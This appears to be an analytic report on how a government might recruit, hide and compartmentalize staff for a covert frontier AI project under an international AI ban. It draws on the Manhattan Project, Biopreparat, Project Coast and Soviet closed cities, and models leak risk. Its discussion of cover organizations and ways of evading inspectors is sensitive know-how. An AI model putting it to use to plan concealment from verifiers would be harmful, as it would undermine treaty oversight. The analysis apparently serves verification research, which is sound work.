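Scientists had other motives. Christy found the project more interesting than teaching twelve hours a week. Leona Marshall Libby, a physicist at Chicago and Hanford, remembered being constantly terrified that Germany was ahead. Dorothy Wilkinson, who operated equipment at Oak Ridge, joined straight from high school because her brother had died at Pearl Harbor.

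Pay, interesting problems and loyalty to a teacher attract recruits in peacetime largely as they do in war. Without a draft, however, a job can't attract people by keeping them out of combat. A covert AI project might also want people indefinitely, whereas Oppenheimer asked them to sign up "more or less for the duration" of the war.

China built its bomb in peacetime, but its leaders still felt threatened by the United States, and later by the Soviet Union as well. The historian Zuoyue Wang sees nationalism as a major reason Chinese physicists took part, so those the state assigned to the project often believed in the work too.

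American work on the hydrogen bomb had a harder start. President Truman ordered its development in January 1950, when many physicists had doubts about it. Truman and Lewis Strauss, a strong supporter of the weapon, believed that Oppenheimer was talking outstanding scientists out of joining. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, testified that Oppenheimer neither hindered the program nor recruited for it, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*. Even by Bradbury's account, Oppenheimer was no longer recruiting as he had in 1943, when he crossed the country finding people, and a project that recruits through respected scientists is in trouble if they stay silent.

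### Which channels could reach AI researchers

Most frontier AI researchers work for private companies, and no government can currently assign them to a job as the Soviet Union assigned Sakharov. The United States ended its draft in 1973. Its Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put government orders first, but it exempts contracts of employment. In June 2025 the army commissioned four technology executives, including Meta's Andrew Bosworth, as reserve officers, but all four had volunteered and the army announced their commissions.

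China phased out the general assignment of graduates to jobs in the 1990s, but its government still has more ways to pressure companies than the American government does, through licenses, state investors and Communist Party committees inside firms. Some Chinese universities also have long-standing ties to weapons work. Physics Today's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* describes Fudan University in Shanghai as sending its best graduates into the nuclear weapons complex.

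Transferring staff within a company would be the easiest way to recruit in either country. The staff would keep their employer, salary and many of their colleagues, so the state wouldn't have to find and persuade them one at a time. But inspectors under an AI agreement would watch the established developers most closely, and they could ask where a company's former training team had gone. A researcher who disliked the new work could also resign, unless the state was willing to stop them.

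Recruiting by personal invitation would avoid using the company, but the government would have to compete with private-sector pay. For a follower team, money would probably be a smaller obstacle than finding a respected researcher to call candidates. A state that has to persuade researchers to join would also have to bargain with them, as Groves did, and some might demand safety rules or a say in how the government used the result. A state that can compel researchers to join avoids much of that bargaining, but it has to watch staff who never agreed to be there.

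### People who say no

A recruiter who can't explain the job has to approach more people than will accept it. If a fraction *a* of candidates say yes, hiring N people means approaching N/*a* candidates, of whom N(1 − *a*)/*a* refuse. The first row of the table uses the acceptance rate at Los Alamos, 15 out of 33, and counts everyone who didn't come as a refusal. The other rows use illustrative rates.

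| Share who accept | Approaches for 43 researchers | Refusals | Approaches for 215 researchers | Refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 45% | 95 | 52 | 473 | 258 |
| 25% | 172 | 129 | 860 | 645 |
| 10% | 430 | 387 | 2,150 | 1,935 |

Under the earlier lenient assumptions, about 550 researchers in the United States and 930 in China would meet the citizenship rules and pass vetting. If researchers accepted at the Los Alamos rate, an American project trying to lead would have to approach most of its pool. If only 10 percent accepted, neither country would have enough people to ask.

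People who refuse the job also add to the risk of exposure. At the invented rate of one leak per thousand people each year, a follower's 155 staff have a 14 percent chance of exposing the project in the first year. Adding 52 people who refused and were equally likely to talk would raise the risk to 19 percent, and adding 387 would raise it to 42 percent. They would know less than the staff, but the project couldn't supervise them, and some would have refused because they thought the work was wrong. If the 52 were five times as likely to talk as the staff, the total risk would be 34 percent.

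The people Los Alamos failed to recruit were less of a threat to its secrecy than people who turned down a secret AI project would be. John van Vleck, who stayed at Harvard, already knew the central secret because he had taken part in the 1942 study that found a bomb feasible. But he and most of the others supported the war, and many were doing secret work themselves. Under an AI agreement, someone who refused an offer might feel obliged to report it, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would protect them if they did.

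Telling candidates less would limit how much people who declined would know, but it would probably also put off senior people who, like Oppenheimer's physicists, want a good reason to move. Vagueness would also protect an AI project less than it protected the Manhattan Project. In 1943 an unexplained government job could have been almost anything. After a ban on frontier research, a specialist in training large models could easily guess the purpose of an unexplained government offer, and might discuss it with friends who had received one too.

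Hanford's recruiters could safely approach far more people than they hired because the jobs looked like ordinary war work. They interviewed more than 225,000 people for 45,000 to 53,000 posts, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hanford Construction Camp*. Most of those who never went to Hanford knew only that DuPont was hiring for a big construction job out west. Even so, DuPont called off Gardner's recruiting in New Mexico just before it began because it feared that people going from there to Hanford might connect the plant with Los Alamos.

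## Civilian cover organizations that hire openly

Hanford's recruiters revealed little because the jobs they offered looked ordinary. A cover organization makes scientists' jobs look ordinary too. It has a real or pretended civilian purpose, so it can advertise posts, and its staff can name their employer to friends and foreign colleagues.

Some cover organizations are empty fronts, with a name and a bank account but little business of their own. States use them mostly to move money and buy equipment. Gould (2005), in *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981 – 1995*, describes a South African front that bought tear gas from a secret factory and resold it to the state's own arms agency, supposedly to keep the agency from learning who had made it. An empty front can pay scientists but has no laboratory for them. A working institute with a hidden wing has laboratories,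 and it produces some genuine civilian research while part of its staff works on weapons. A lawful employer with a small hidden team may look much the same from outside, but nearly everyone there does legitimate work and may never learn what a few colleagues are doing.

### Biopreparat

Biopreparat, officially a Soviet pharmaceutical agency, ran the civilian side of the largest biological weapons program any country has had. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the Soviet Union decided between 1969 and 1971 to expand the program, and created Biopreparat by secret edict in 1971. It then signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, in April 1972. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), the memoir of Ken Alibek, who rose to be Biopreparat's first deputy chief, instead puts the agency's founding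 in 1973, after another secret decree.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, was the main scientific advocate of the expansion. He worried that the country was falling behind in genetic engineering. He reportedly said that the party's Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs but would fully support anyone who offered it one weapon. Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but several former weapons scientists said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons research and used it to gain power and money for his field. In 1974 another edict set up a program to apply biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Biopreparat's cover was therefore partly true, since the Soviet Union did want a civilian biotechnology industry, and this gave new institutes an obvious reason to exist.

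Over the next decade, the government built dozens of weapons installations disguised as centers of medical or pharmaceutical research. Those run by Biopreparat included the Institute of Applied Microbiology at Obolensk and the Institute of Immunology at Lyubuchany, both near Moscow, the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, and Vektor, a virus research center in Siberia. They took their orders from a directorate of the Defense Ministry that used a post-office box number as cover. Four institutes of the Academy of Sciences also joined the program, but they were probably closer to lawful employers with hidden teams, since they were established centers of basic research.

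Estimates of Biopreparat's staff range from 30,000 to 40,000, but both figures seem to come from Alibek. His memoir gives about 30,000 in the late 1980s, out of more than 60,000 in the whole program. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* (1999), which also cites Alibek, gives 40,000 out of 70,000. About 9,000 of the 40,000 were scientists and engineers. The program totals include testing, production and equipment design as well as research, and neither source separates Biopreparat's weapons staff from any employees who made ordinary medicines.

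### What Biopreparat's staff knew

Biopreparat recruited some of its scientists before they had finished their studies. In April 1975, two months before Alibek graduated from the Tomsk Medical Institute, a recruiter in civilian clothes came from Moscow. Alibek was an army officer, but Biopreparat gave its military staff cover identities as ordinary scientists. He never wore his uniform, and he carried two versions of his internal passport, one describing him as a civilian employee.

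Zilinskas (2006) explains in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* that the Soviet government attached a cover story, called a "legend", to every secret activity. Biopreparat's legend for the general public was that it was a drug agency. If a local official grew curious about an institute, its staff would say that the research was defensive and therefore secret. This was believable because the Soviet Union had a secret defensive program, known as Problem 5. The weapons program was code-named Ferment, and access required a special "F" clearance, which very few people held at first.

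Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former scientists from the Soviet biological weapons program for their 2012 history of it. All those who had worked in secret weapons laboratories remembered compulsory briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, justified the work by saying that the United States was developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude. President Nixon had in fact ended the American program in 1969. But a US disinformation campaign in the late 1960s had falsely hinted at a secret one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, and may have strengthened Soviet suspicions.

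Zilinskas writes that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work, though he gives no figure. The people he and Leitenberg interviewed came from the secret laboratories and probably knew more than the average employee. Even senior staff had limited access, and none of the scientists interviewed had a high enough clearance to know how the armed forces planned to use the weapons.

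Many others must have known or guessed something. Superiors warned Alibek to be careful what he said to junior employees. He never confided in his driver, but he assumed the man drew his own conclusions from overheard bits of conversation.

The program also used the work of people who knew nothing about it. The Health Ministry ran a network of anti-plague institutes that studied dangerous diseases for public health and defense. Their scientists had orders to report especially virulent strains to Biopreparat and the Defense Ministry, whose analysts followed all their projects and asked for whatever looked useful. From 1983 to 1990, the institute at Volgograd supplied cultures and laboratory methods for two animal diseases that also infect people, and Obolensk made weapons from them. Nobody in the defensive program, except perhaps a few directors, had been told about Ferment. A hidden team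 can therefore be much smaller than the group of researchers whose work it uses.

Alibek thought the civilian identity was valuable. In a passage Gould quotes, he wrote that it let Biopreparat attend international conferences and obtain disease strains from foreign collections, which a military laboratory could never have done. The cover also lasted a long time. Western intelligence on the program was poor throughout the 1970s and only a little better in the 1980s. Scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992 revealed the program's full size.

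### Project Coast

South Africa used the same method on a far smaller scale. In 1981 its apartheid government began Project Coast, a chemical and biological weapons program run by a military doctor, Wouter Basson. Gould and Folb (2002), in *Project Coast*, conclude that the program's products were mainly for controlling crowds and assassinating opponents. Two front companies did most of the scientific work. Delta G Scientific did the chemical work at Midrand, between Pretoria and Johannesburg, on a site among other chemical firms, and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories did the biological work outside Pretoria, near other agricultural businesses.

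Although both companies could hire as private firms, they found their first scientists through personal contacts. Basson went to Willie Basson (no relation), the head of chemistry at his old university, spoke vaguely about a chemical threat to South Africans, and asked for a plan for a defensive laboratory. The university gave its permission, and the professor soon had three young scientists working with him. At Roodeplaat, a veterinarian named Daan Goosen brought in colleagues he trusted. The companies could offer much higher salaries than the army, and they let scientists keep up their contacts abroad. According to NTI's *South Africa Chemical Overview*, Delta G's private status also made it easier to recruit top scientists and buy materials overseas.

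The scientific teams were small. Delta G had 165 employees in 1987, and Gould estimates that about 20 of them were scientists. NTI, however, puts the company's peak at about 120 people. Roodeplaat had 11 graduates and 20 technicians. Together the two companies had about 30 scientists, fewer than the 43 researchers estimated earlier for the AI follower team.

Both companies had to do some commercial work to look like real businesses. Roodeplaat presented itself as a contract laboratory for drug, farming and veterinary research. Its head of laboratory services said that commercial work grew from 5 percent of its projects to about 30 percent but never took more than 10 percent of the budget. Roodeplaat adopted the usual standards of laboratory practice only shortly before its privatization in 1991, and this delay had made its services harder to sell. Delta G converted a waste-treatment plant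 to make a herbicide for sugar cane, partly to support its cover.

All the scientists signed secrecy agreements and went through security checks, so they had reason to suspect a military connection, but some junior staff apparently missed it. Lucia Steenkamp didn't know that Delta G was a military front when she was doing a doctorate there on molecules relevant to AIDS research. Every four months she reported to Basson, who she thought was a client from Armscor, the state arms agency. The job gave her a salary and a degree, but ten years later she still believed her doctoral work was classified, which made it less useful to her as a public record.

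Secrecy also made the companies hard to manage. Roodeplaat's second managing director, a former special-forces dentist, testified that he knew nothing about its scientific work. Without clear instructions, the microbiologists chose projects that interested them and got approval by writing that the projects had a "military application". One set out to make a vaccine for sheep, though he realized his method could also help somebody produce a weapon. A cover organization attracts scientists by offering them real research, which they may then prefer to the secret work.

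The generals who were supposed to supervise Project Coast relied largely on what Basson told them. Roodeplaat's director put R50,000 into its shares and received R4 million when the company was privatized. An auditor believed about R37 million of the project's money had been misappropriated, but in 2002 a court acquitted Basson of every charge. The two companies cost about R226 million, including their privatization, which was more than half of the project's funding.

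The cover worked only moderately well. Other scientists in Pretoria jokingly called Delta G "the secretive organization", but in the fearful atmosphere of the time nobody inquired further. Gould presents evidence that the United States had enough information to know about the program but did not press South Africa to end it until 1993.

### Animal feed in Iraq and job offers from Iran

Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's biological weapons program produced large quantities of anthrax and botulinum toxin at its Al Hakam plant. After the war, Iraq told United Nations inspectors, who had the right to visit, that the plant made protein for animal feed, and the equipment suited either purpose. Although the inspectors knew where the plant was and already suspected Iraq, Iraq kept to this story for about four years, until it admitted in 1995 that it had made weapons there. Inspectors had the plant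 demolished the following year.

Iran reportedly used civilian contacts to look for weapons scientists in the 1990s. Iranian delegations visited former Biopreparat institutes and usually asked about scientific exchanges or business. Two Russian scientists said the visitors had invited them to help develop biological weapons, according to a New York Times report cited by Issues in Science and Technology. Offers reached $5,000 a month, more than a Russian scientist could earn at home in a year. Most scientists refused, but the Russians interviewed said at least five colleagues had gone to work in Iran. An Iranian opposition group named the Pasteur Institute, a medical research center, among the employers of Russian weapons experts. The group wanted to discredit the government, so its claim may be unreliable.

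### How well an AI company could serve as cover

An AI company would be better cover than a drug agency in several ways. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, companies could still run existing AI systems and train small ones. An engineer who makes a permitted model cheaper to run uses many of the same skills as one who trains a forbidden model. The company would earn money from its lawful work, whereas Biopreparat and Roodeplaat depended on the state. Its employees would also be used to not knowing what other teams did, because AI companies already guard their training methods as trade secrets.

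Cover would also weaken one of the tests suggested earlier, looking for qualified researchers with no visible occupation. The test would miss someone who works at a known company and occasionally publishes on medical imaging. To catch them, inspectors would have to find out whether the visible work accounted for all of their time.

Open hiring also partly solves the problem of refusals. A candidate who turns down an ordinary job at an AI company learns nothing about a secret project. The company can watch new employees for a year or two before inviting a few to join the project. But it eventually has to tell them the truth, and those who then refuse will know far more than a stranger who turned down a vague offer, including the names of some of the people involved.

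If the follower team's researchers spent 10 percent of their time on the cover organization's lawful work, the project would need 48 of them instead of 43 to do the same amount of secret work. At 30 percent, it would need 62. A state could probably afford that, but the extra 19 might be hard to find in a country with few qualified researchers.

Colleagues with partial knowledge could be a bigger problem. Suppose a company of 500 people conceals the follower team of 155. At the invented rate used earlier, the team alone had a 14 percent risk of exposure in the first year. If the other 345 employees are a tenth as likely as team members to expose it, the risk rises to 17 percent. If they are just as likely, it rises to 39 percent. Good cover therefore requires that the rest of the staff can work beside the project without understanding it.

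Biology projects could often hide their purpose from their own researchers, because defensive and offensive research differ largely in how the results will be used. A microbiologist at Volgograd could study a dangerous strain for years without seeing a weapon. The draft AI agreement sets some of its limits by the size of a training run, which is harder to disguise. Anyone who knows how many chips a run used, and for how long, can work out roughly whether it passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and could therefore tell that a run that large wasn't for the small medical model described in a cover story.

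Research into algorithms would be much easier to disguise than the final training run because it often needs only a few chips. A researcher could describe a banned improvement in training as work on a permitted product. A lawful employer with a small hidden team could hide the early research fairly well but would have trouble hiding the final training run from its own engineers.

### Why the best cover attracts inspectors

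Biopreparat's long success is a poor guide to what would happen under an AI agreement, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. For its first 15 years, no foreign official had the right to enter Obolensk and ask what the scientists were working on. The draft AI agreement provides for auditors and for tracking researchers who used to work on banned topics. Established AI developers would have the most believable reasons for employing such people, but inspectors would also look there first.

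Al Hakam shows that a government can maintain a false story about a known site for years. But Iraq had to explain only what the plant's machines were for. An AI developer would also have to account for the computing it used and the working time of people whose expertise inspectors already knew about. Hiding thirty researchers among several hundred would be easier than hiding them in an otherwise empty front organization, but their managers would need to show lawful results that plausibly took thirty people to produce.

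A state could choose a less obvious employer, such as a weather institute or a carmaker, that auditors might visit less often. Such an employer has good reason to hire some AI specialists, but much less reason to hire dozens of people who used to train frontier models. Inspectors who tracked those people from job to job could notice them gathering there, even if they had never considered inspecting the employer.

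## Dividing the work so that few people understand it

Compartmentalization means dividing work so that each person learns only what their own task requires. Someone who passes vetting and later talks can then reveal only one piece of the project. Compartmentalization can also help keep up a cover story, which is easier when most of the staff believe it too. The drawback is that two people who could solve a problem together may never find out that they share it.

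### A workforce that mostly didn't know

The Manhattan Project depended on compartmentalization because it was enormous and its staff kept leaving. It had 125,310 workers at its peak in 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). By December 1946 it had hired about 610,000 people, though some may have been counted twice, and more than 560,000 had left.

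Many left because construction was finished or the war was over, but turnover was also high during the work. Hanford's construction force lost an average of 20 percent of its workers a month, which implies a typical stay of about five months. The monthly rate for people running the plants at Oak Ridge was 6.6 percent, suggesting a stay of about 15 months.

At Hanford, three construction workers resigned for every one that managers dismissed. Of those who resigned, 26 percent gave illness as the reason, 19 percent were moving away, 14 percent had found another job and 13 percent disliked the working conditions. Only 2 percent complained about wages. At the Oak Ridge plants, managers dismissed more than 40 percent of those who left.

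Workers who quit took what they knew with them, so the project couldn't safely tell them what they were building. Historian Alexandra Levy says in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* that officials deliberately kept the purpose from most of the more than 600,000 people involved. Many learned it from radio reports about Hiroshima, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. There seems to be no exact count of those who knew. By Wellerstein's figures, the Los Alamos operation had at most a couple of thousand contractor employees. Even if all of them knew, and an equal number of people elsewhere did too, that would be only about 3 percent of the peak workforce.

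### What Groves's rules required

The Manhattan District's rules allowed people only the classified information their jobs required. Managers had to organize employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

General Groves applied the same principle to documents and purchasing. His staff divided up the blueprints for the production plants so that no recipient could see much of the whole. They told manufacturers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and had plant managers spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At one uranium plant in Oak Ridge, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and its product.

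The secrecy extended to Congress. When the Manhattan Project needed at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year, its leaders briefed three members of the House and four senators, who kept the purpose from nearly all their colleagues.

Laboratories needed written agreements before they could share results. In June 1943 Groves met Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the plutonium research at Chicago, to settle what Chicago and Los Alamos could share. The two laboratories could exchange only information that would help the work at both places. The agreement named the people who could exchange it and ruled out some subjects, including production reactors and schedules. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

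These rules couldn't stop experts from working out the project's purpose. According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, seven Indian scientists visiting the United States in early 1945 asked about touring the uranium plant in Tennessee. Alarmed security officers looked for a leak, but the visitors said they had deduced what the Americans were doing.

### Oppenheimer's exception

Oppenheimer accepted tight controls between Los Alamos and the outside world in return for freer discussion within the laboratory. Under the policy he set in June 1943, people could read any document that would help them work more effectively. The policy didn't regulate conversation, though it urged people to think before they spoke. He also started a colloquium, which soon became weekly, where scientists from different groups heard about one another's problems.

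Groves complained that the Los Alamos colloquium covered too much of the overall project. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and they agreed to admit scientists but not technicians, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed that information.

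Oppenheimer had a good reason besides morale for letting scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work openly. Nobody could predict which specialist would need which result, because an atomic bomb had never been built. But this openness also gave a disloyal scientist more to steal, and at least two of the scientists there were spying for the Soviet Union.

### What the rules cost

Leo Szilard, who spent the war at the Chicago laboratory, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by 18 months. Leviero reported the testimony in the New York Times article *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. Szilard said the rules had kept American scientists from putting "2 and 2" together, so they failed to see that they could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb. British scientists, including Frisch and Peierls, were free to combine what they knew, and their conclusions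 reached the United States in mid-1941. Szilard thought the Americans should have reached the same conclusions by the fall of 1940 and could then have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

Szilard's dates don't fit very well with blaming Groves. A civilian committee imposed the restrictions of 1940, and the army took over only in 1942. The ignorance he described also lasted less than a year before the British report ended it, so something else must account for the rest of the 18 months. Szilard also had personal reasons to resent the system. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Groves once drafted a letter proposing to intern him for the rest of the war, and kept him under surveillance even though it turned up nothing.

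But others made similar complaints while the work was under way. In December 1942 Compton suggested exempting more senior people from the restrictions, because he feared that poor communication was delaying solutions. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month and said that the policy meant doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". Szilard also testified that the rules had stopped Americans from discussing plutonium production with a smaller Canadian team, who he said went on to develop a better process.

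Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that soldiers with technical training there were running calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell the soldiers about the bomb, they invented better methods and finished nine problems in three months. Feynman liked telling stories and may have embellished this one, and practice probably explains some of the improvement.

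He also recalled going to Oak Ridge to explain how to store enriched uranium safely. The people handling it had not known how easily a large amount in one place could start a chain reaction.

Groves thought compartmentalization made people more efficient as well as more discreet, because it made them "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. James Franck, a German-born physicist at Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the army had been right to insist on secrecy, but said it had wasted talent and precious time. The project delivered a bomb in about three years, so the rules didn't prevent it from succeeding. This is weaker evidence about the effects of dividing research, because the laboratory that designed the bomb also had the freest discussion.

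### What makes work divisible

Compartmentalization worked well at the production plants partly because their procedures were stable. An operator at the electromagnetic plant could learn to keep a needle in the right range by turning knobs, without learning any physics. Operators needed an expert only when the machine did something unexpected.

The parts also depended on each other in only a few simple ways. A plant that made uranium-235 had to deliver a certain amount at a certain purity, and Los Alamos could use the uranium without knowing how the plant worked. Two teams that have to renegotiate every week what they deliver to each other will soon learn a good deal about each other's work.

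Finally, most tasks at the plants didn't reveal the goal. Pouring concrete for a reactor is much like pouring it for anything else, while designing the explosive charges around a plutonium core reveals more.

### Which parts of AI work can be divided

Data preparation meets these conditions fairly well. A team can follow a list of rules to remove duplicates and rubbish from raw text without learning which model will use it. People who write and grade training examples can work the same way, and many already do for outside contractors. The subject of their examples might reveal something about the model, but programming exercises are useful for training both permitted and banned models.

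Technicians can replace failed chips and repair cooling systems without knowing what the computers are calculating, though they may guess the size of a training run from the number of chips in use.

Experiment design is much harder to divide. A researcher choosing the next test needs to know what colleagues have tried, including what failed, or the team will repeat the same failures. Splitting a follower's 43 researchers into four nearly equal groups would reduce the number of pairs who could talk freely from 903 to 210. Most pairs would never need to talk, but a manager can't know in advance which ones will need to.

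Debugging a large training run is harder still. If a model suddenly gets worse during training, the cause might be corrupted data, a faulty chip, a software bug or a flaw in the model's design. Four teams could each check their own part and find nothing wrong, because the fault might appear only when the parts work together. Somebody has to examine the whole system quickly, while thousands of expensive chips sit idle or do useless work.

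Shared code causes a similar problem every day. Engineers who write training software need to know the model's design to split it efficiently across many chips, and a change by one team can break another team's work. A project could give each team its own section of the code, but the people who maintained the connections between sections would still learn a great deal.

A project that is catching up can divide its work more easily than one in the lead because it can turn published methods into fixed procedures. A leading project trying five approaches at once could give each to an isolated group so that no researcher knows all five, but each group would probably repeat some of the others' mistakes.

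### Why ideas are harder to protect than model weights

A finished model's parameters, or weights, are a large file that a company can lock away on a few servers. The ideas behind the model are spread across code, documents, slides, chat messages and people's heads. For the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 specialists in AI and security about how to protect such ideas. They identified 44 ways an outsider could obtain them, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and getting a former employee to reveal them in conversation.

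An idea's value has little to do with how hard it is to steal. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The specialists worried most about people, especially staff who accidentally reveal secrets at a conference or a party, because no computer system can prevent that.

The study sets out five levels of protection, each designed for a stronger attacker.

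| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the limits it adds | Effect on work |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic computer security | Very small |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it | Small |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal staff | Formal compartments with access lists and their own secrecy contracts | Noticeable |
| 4 | Most state operations | Encryption between compartments, two-person access, soundproof rooms | Reshapes the organization |
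| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Isolated sites, and nobody in more than one top compartment | Severe |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the rule against belonging to two top compartments is particularly hard to apply in AI, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Their specialists disagreed about whether the highest levels were worth the trouble. Hardly any of them disputed that those levels would greatly reduce productivity, though the study doesn't measure by how much.

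AI tools can also weaken the divisions. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may show an engineer information from a compartment the engineer isn't allowed to see. A project could give each compartment a separate assistant, but each assistant could then draw on less code and would probably be less useful.

The five levels protect methods from theft, but a covert project also has to hide its existence, which an employee can reveal in one sentence.

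### How AI companies limit what staff know

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used milder forms of compartmentalization. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that the company told staff about each major improvement in training efficiency only if they needed to know. Very few people could therefore leak all of the improvements, though more could leak one.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI called its system for restricting access to information "information tenting". During o1's development, staff had to check that a colleague was inside the project's "tent" before discussing it in a shared office. Some people found work difficult at first because they had access to either everything or nothing. OpenAI later gave more people access to the parts they needed.

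Both companies kept producing leading models, so some compartmentalization is evidently compatible with frontier research. These reports don't measure how much it slowed researchers down. The companies hid how they built their models, but every employee already knew that they were building them.

### Thirty people who know, or three hundred

A hypothetical covert project has 500 staff, slightly fewer than the earlier estimate for the leading team. In one version 30 of them know its aim, and in the other 300 do. Each person who knows has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the project in a year, an invented figure, and each person who doesn't know is a tenth as likely to expose it.

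Researchers who know the aim can also work faster, because they can discuss problems directly. Suppose a research task that crosses a compartment takes three times as long because the request has to go through a manager. If such tasks make up 10 percent of the work when 300 people know the aim, the work takes 1.2 times as long as it would without compartments. If they make up 50 percent when only 30 people know, it takes twice as long. A goal that the more open team reaches in three years would take the other team five.

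| | 30 know the aim | 300 know the aim |
|---|---:|---:|
| Risk of exposure in the first year | 7% | 27% |
| Time to reach the goal | 5 years | 3 years |
| Total risk of exposure by then | 32% | 62% |

Keeping the aim from most of the staff halves the total risk here, even though the project lasts two years longer. The extra two years cancel out that benefit if staff who don't know the aim are more than about 43 percent as likely to expose the project as those who do. Turnover would raise the total risk in both cases, because former staff can still talk.

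It would also be hard to keep the number of people who know at 30. If 215 of the 500 are researchers, as in the earlier estimate, at least 185 of them would have to work on a frontier model without realizing it. If they all guessed but managers kept the compartments, the project would still take five years and its total risk would rise to 70 percent, higher than in the version where 300 people knew from the start. If managers instead told all 215 researchers and the project finished in three years, the risk would be 52 percent.

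## Closed cities and limits on travel

Compartmentalization limits what people can reveal after they leave a secret project. A government can also try to stop them from leaving. The mildest method is to make staff ask permission before they travel abroad, but otherwise let them live normally. A closed city is more restrictive. Its residents need a permit even to visit the next town, though they keep their families and salaries. The harshest method is to imprison people and make them do research.

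A government might want to stop staff from leaving because former members can still expose the project. Suppose a tenth of the follower team's 155 members leave each year and the project replaces them. At the invented rate used earlier, the current staff have a 54 percent chance of exposing the project within five years. Former members raise the risk to 61 percent if they are as likely to talk as current staff, and to 79 percent if they are five times as likely because nobody watches them any more. If nobody could leave, the risk would stay at 54 percent, unless confinement made the staff more likely to talk.

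### Arzamas-16 and the other nuclear cities

The Soviet Union built ten closed cities for its nuclear weapons program. *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, 1999) gives their population in 1999 as about 750,000, while NTI's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities* gives 600,000. Only about 130,000 people worked at nuclear facilities. Most of the others were presumably the workers' families and the teachers, doctors and shop workers who served them. The armed forces had many more closed towns. Russia's official list in 1992 had 47 closed settlements with about 1.5 million inhabitants, according to *Архипелаг «ЗАТО»* (1997).

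Arzamas-16 was the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, and its residents called it "Los Arzamas". The government founded it in April 1946 at a former monastery in Sarov, about 400 kilometers from Moscow. About 10,000 prisoners built the laboratories and housing, and the authorities then forced most of them to settle in the remote Far East to keep the place secret. Scientists started work in the spring of 1947. Officials removed Sarov from all maps that year, and by 1948 security forces had cut it off completely.

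Interior Ministry troops patrolled a double fence around each nuclear city, and more fences surrounded the laboratories and plants inside. Each city's code name combined the name of a city 50 to 100 kilometers away with a postal number. Officials first called the Sarov laboratory Arzamas-60 but worried that the number might reveal its distance from Arzamas, which was 60 kilometers, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017). They also registered Sarov's residents as living in Moscow and gave them a Moscow post-office box for their letters.

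Informers were everywhere in the closed cities. Scientists used code words for sensitive terms, such as "zero points" for neutrons, and had to write their reports by hand because the authorities didn't trust typists. In *Atomized urbanism*, Siddiqi (2021) argues that the cities took their physical isolation and misleading language from the Soviet labor camps.

### From confinement to weekly passes

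In the early years, the authorities took away specialists' passports and let them out only in exceptional circumstances, such as the death of a close relative or urgent medical treatment. According to Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia*, applicants had to prove that the trip was necessary, give their route and promise to keep the secret, and officials gave them a cover story to use outside. One old woman who wanted to leave Ozersk, the plutonium-producing city in the Urals, needed the signatures of three senior officials, including the head of the Soviet atomic agency.

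The Guardian's *The graveyard of the Earth* (2016) says that for the first eight years Ozersk's residents could not leave, write letters or contact relatives outside. The ban on letters can't have been complete, because censors were reading the residents' mail.

The rules loosened in 1954, the year after Stalin died. From 1957 residents could get long-term passes, which at first let them out once a week. Anyone who came back late could lose the pass for three months. By the 1970s and 1980s, families could travel fairly normally within the country if they kept quiet about where they lived. Nadezhda Kutepova, who grew up in Ozersk, visited her grandmother every summer. Her parents told her never to say where she came from and to get away from anyone who asked. Her birth certificate and passport gave Chelyabinsk, the regional capital, as her birthplace. The government didn't officially acknowledge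 the nuclear cities until 1992.

### Why many residents wanted to stay

The state compensated residents well for these restrictions. Workers earned 15 to 20 percent extra, food supplies were reliable, and the cities had better housing and health care than most of the country, as well as their own schools and cinemas. Lev Altshuler, a physicist at Arzamas-16, recalled that "our families experienced no needs." Ozersk was much worse at first, with poor housing and a lot of alcoholism, but conditions improved in the 1950s. At one point its residents owned between two and twenty times as many cars and appliances as the average Soviet citizen.

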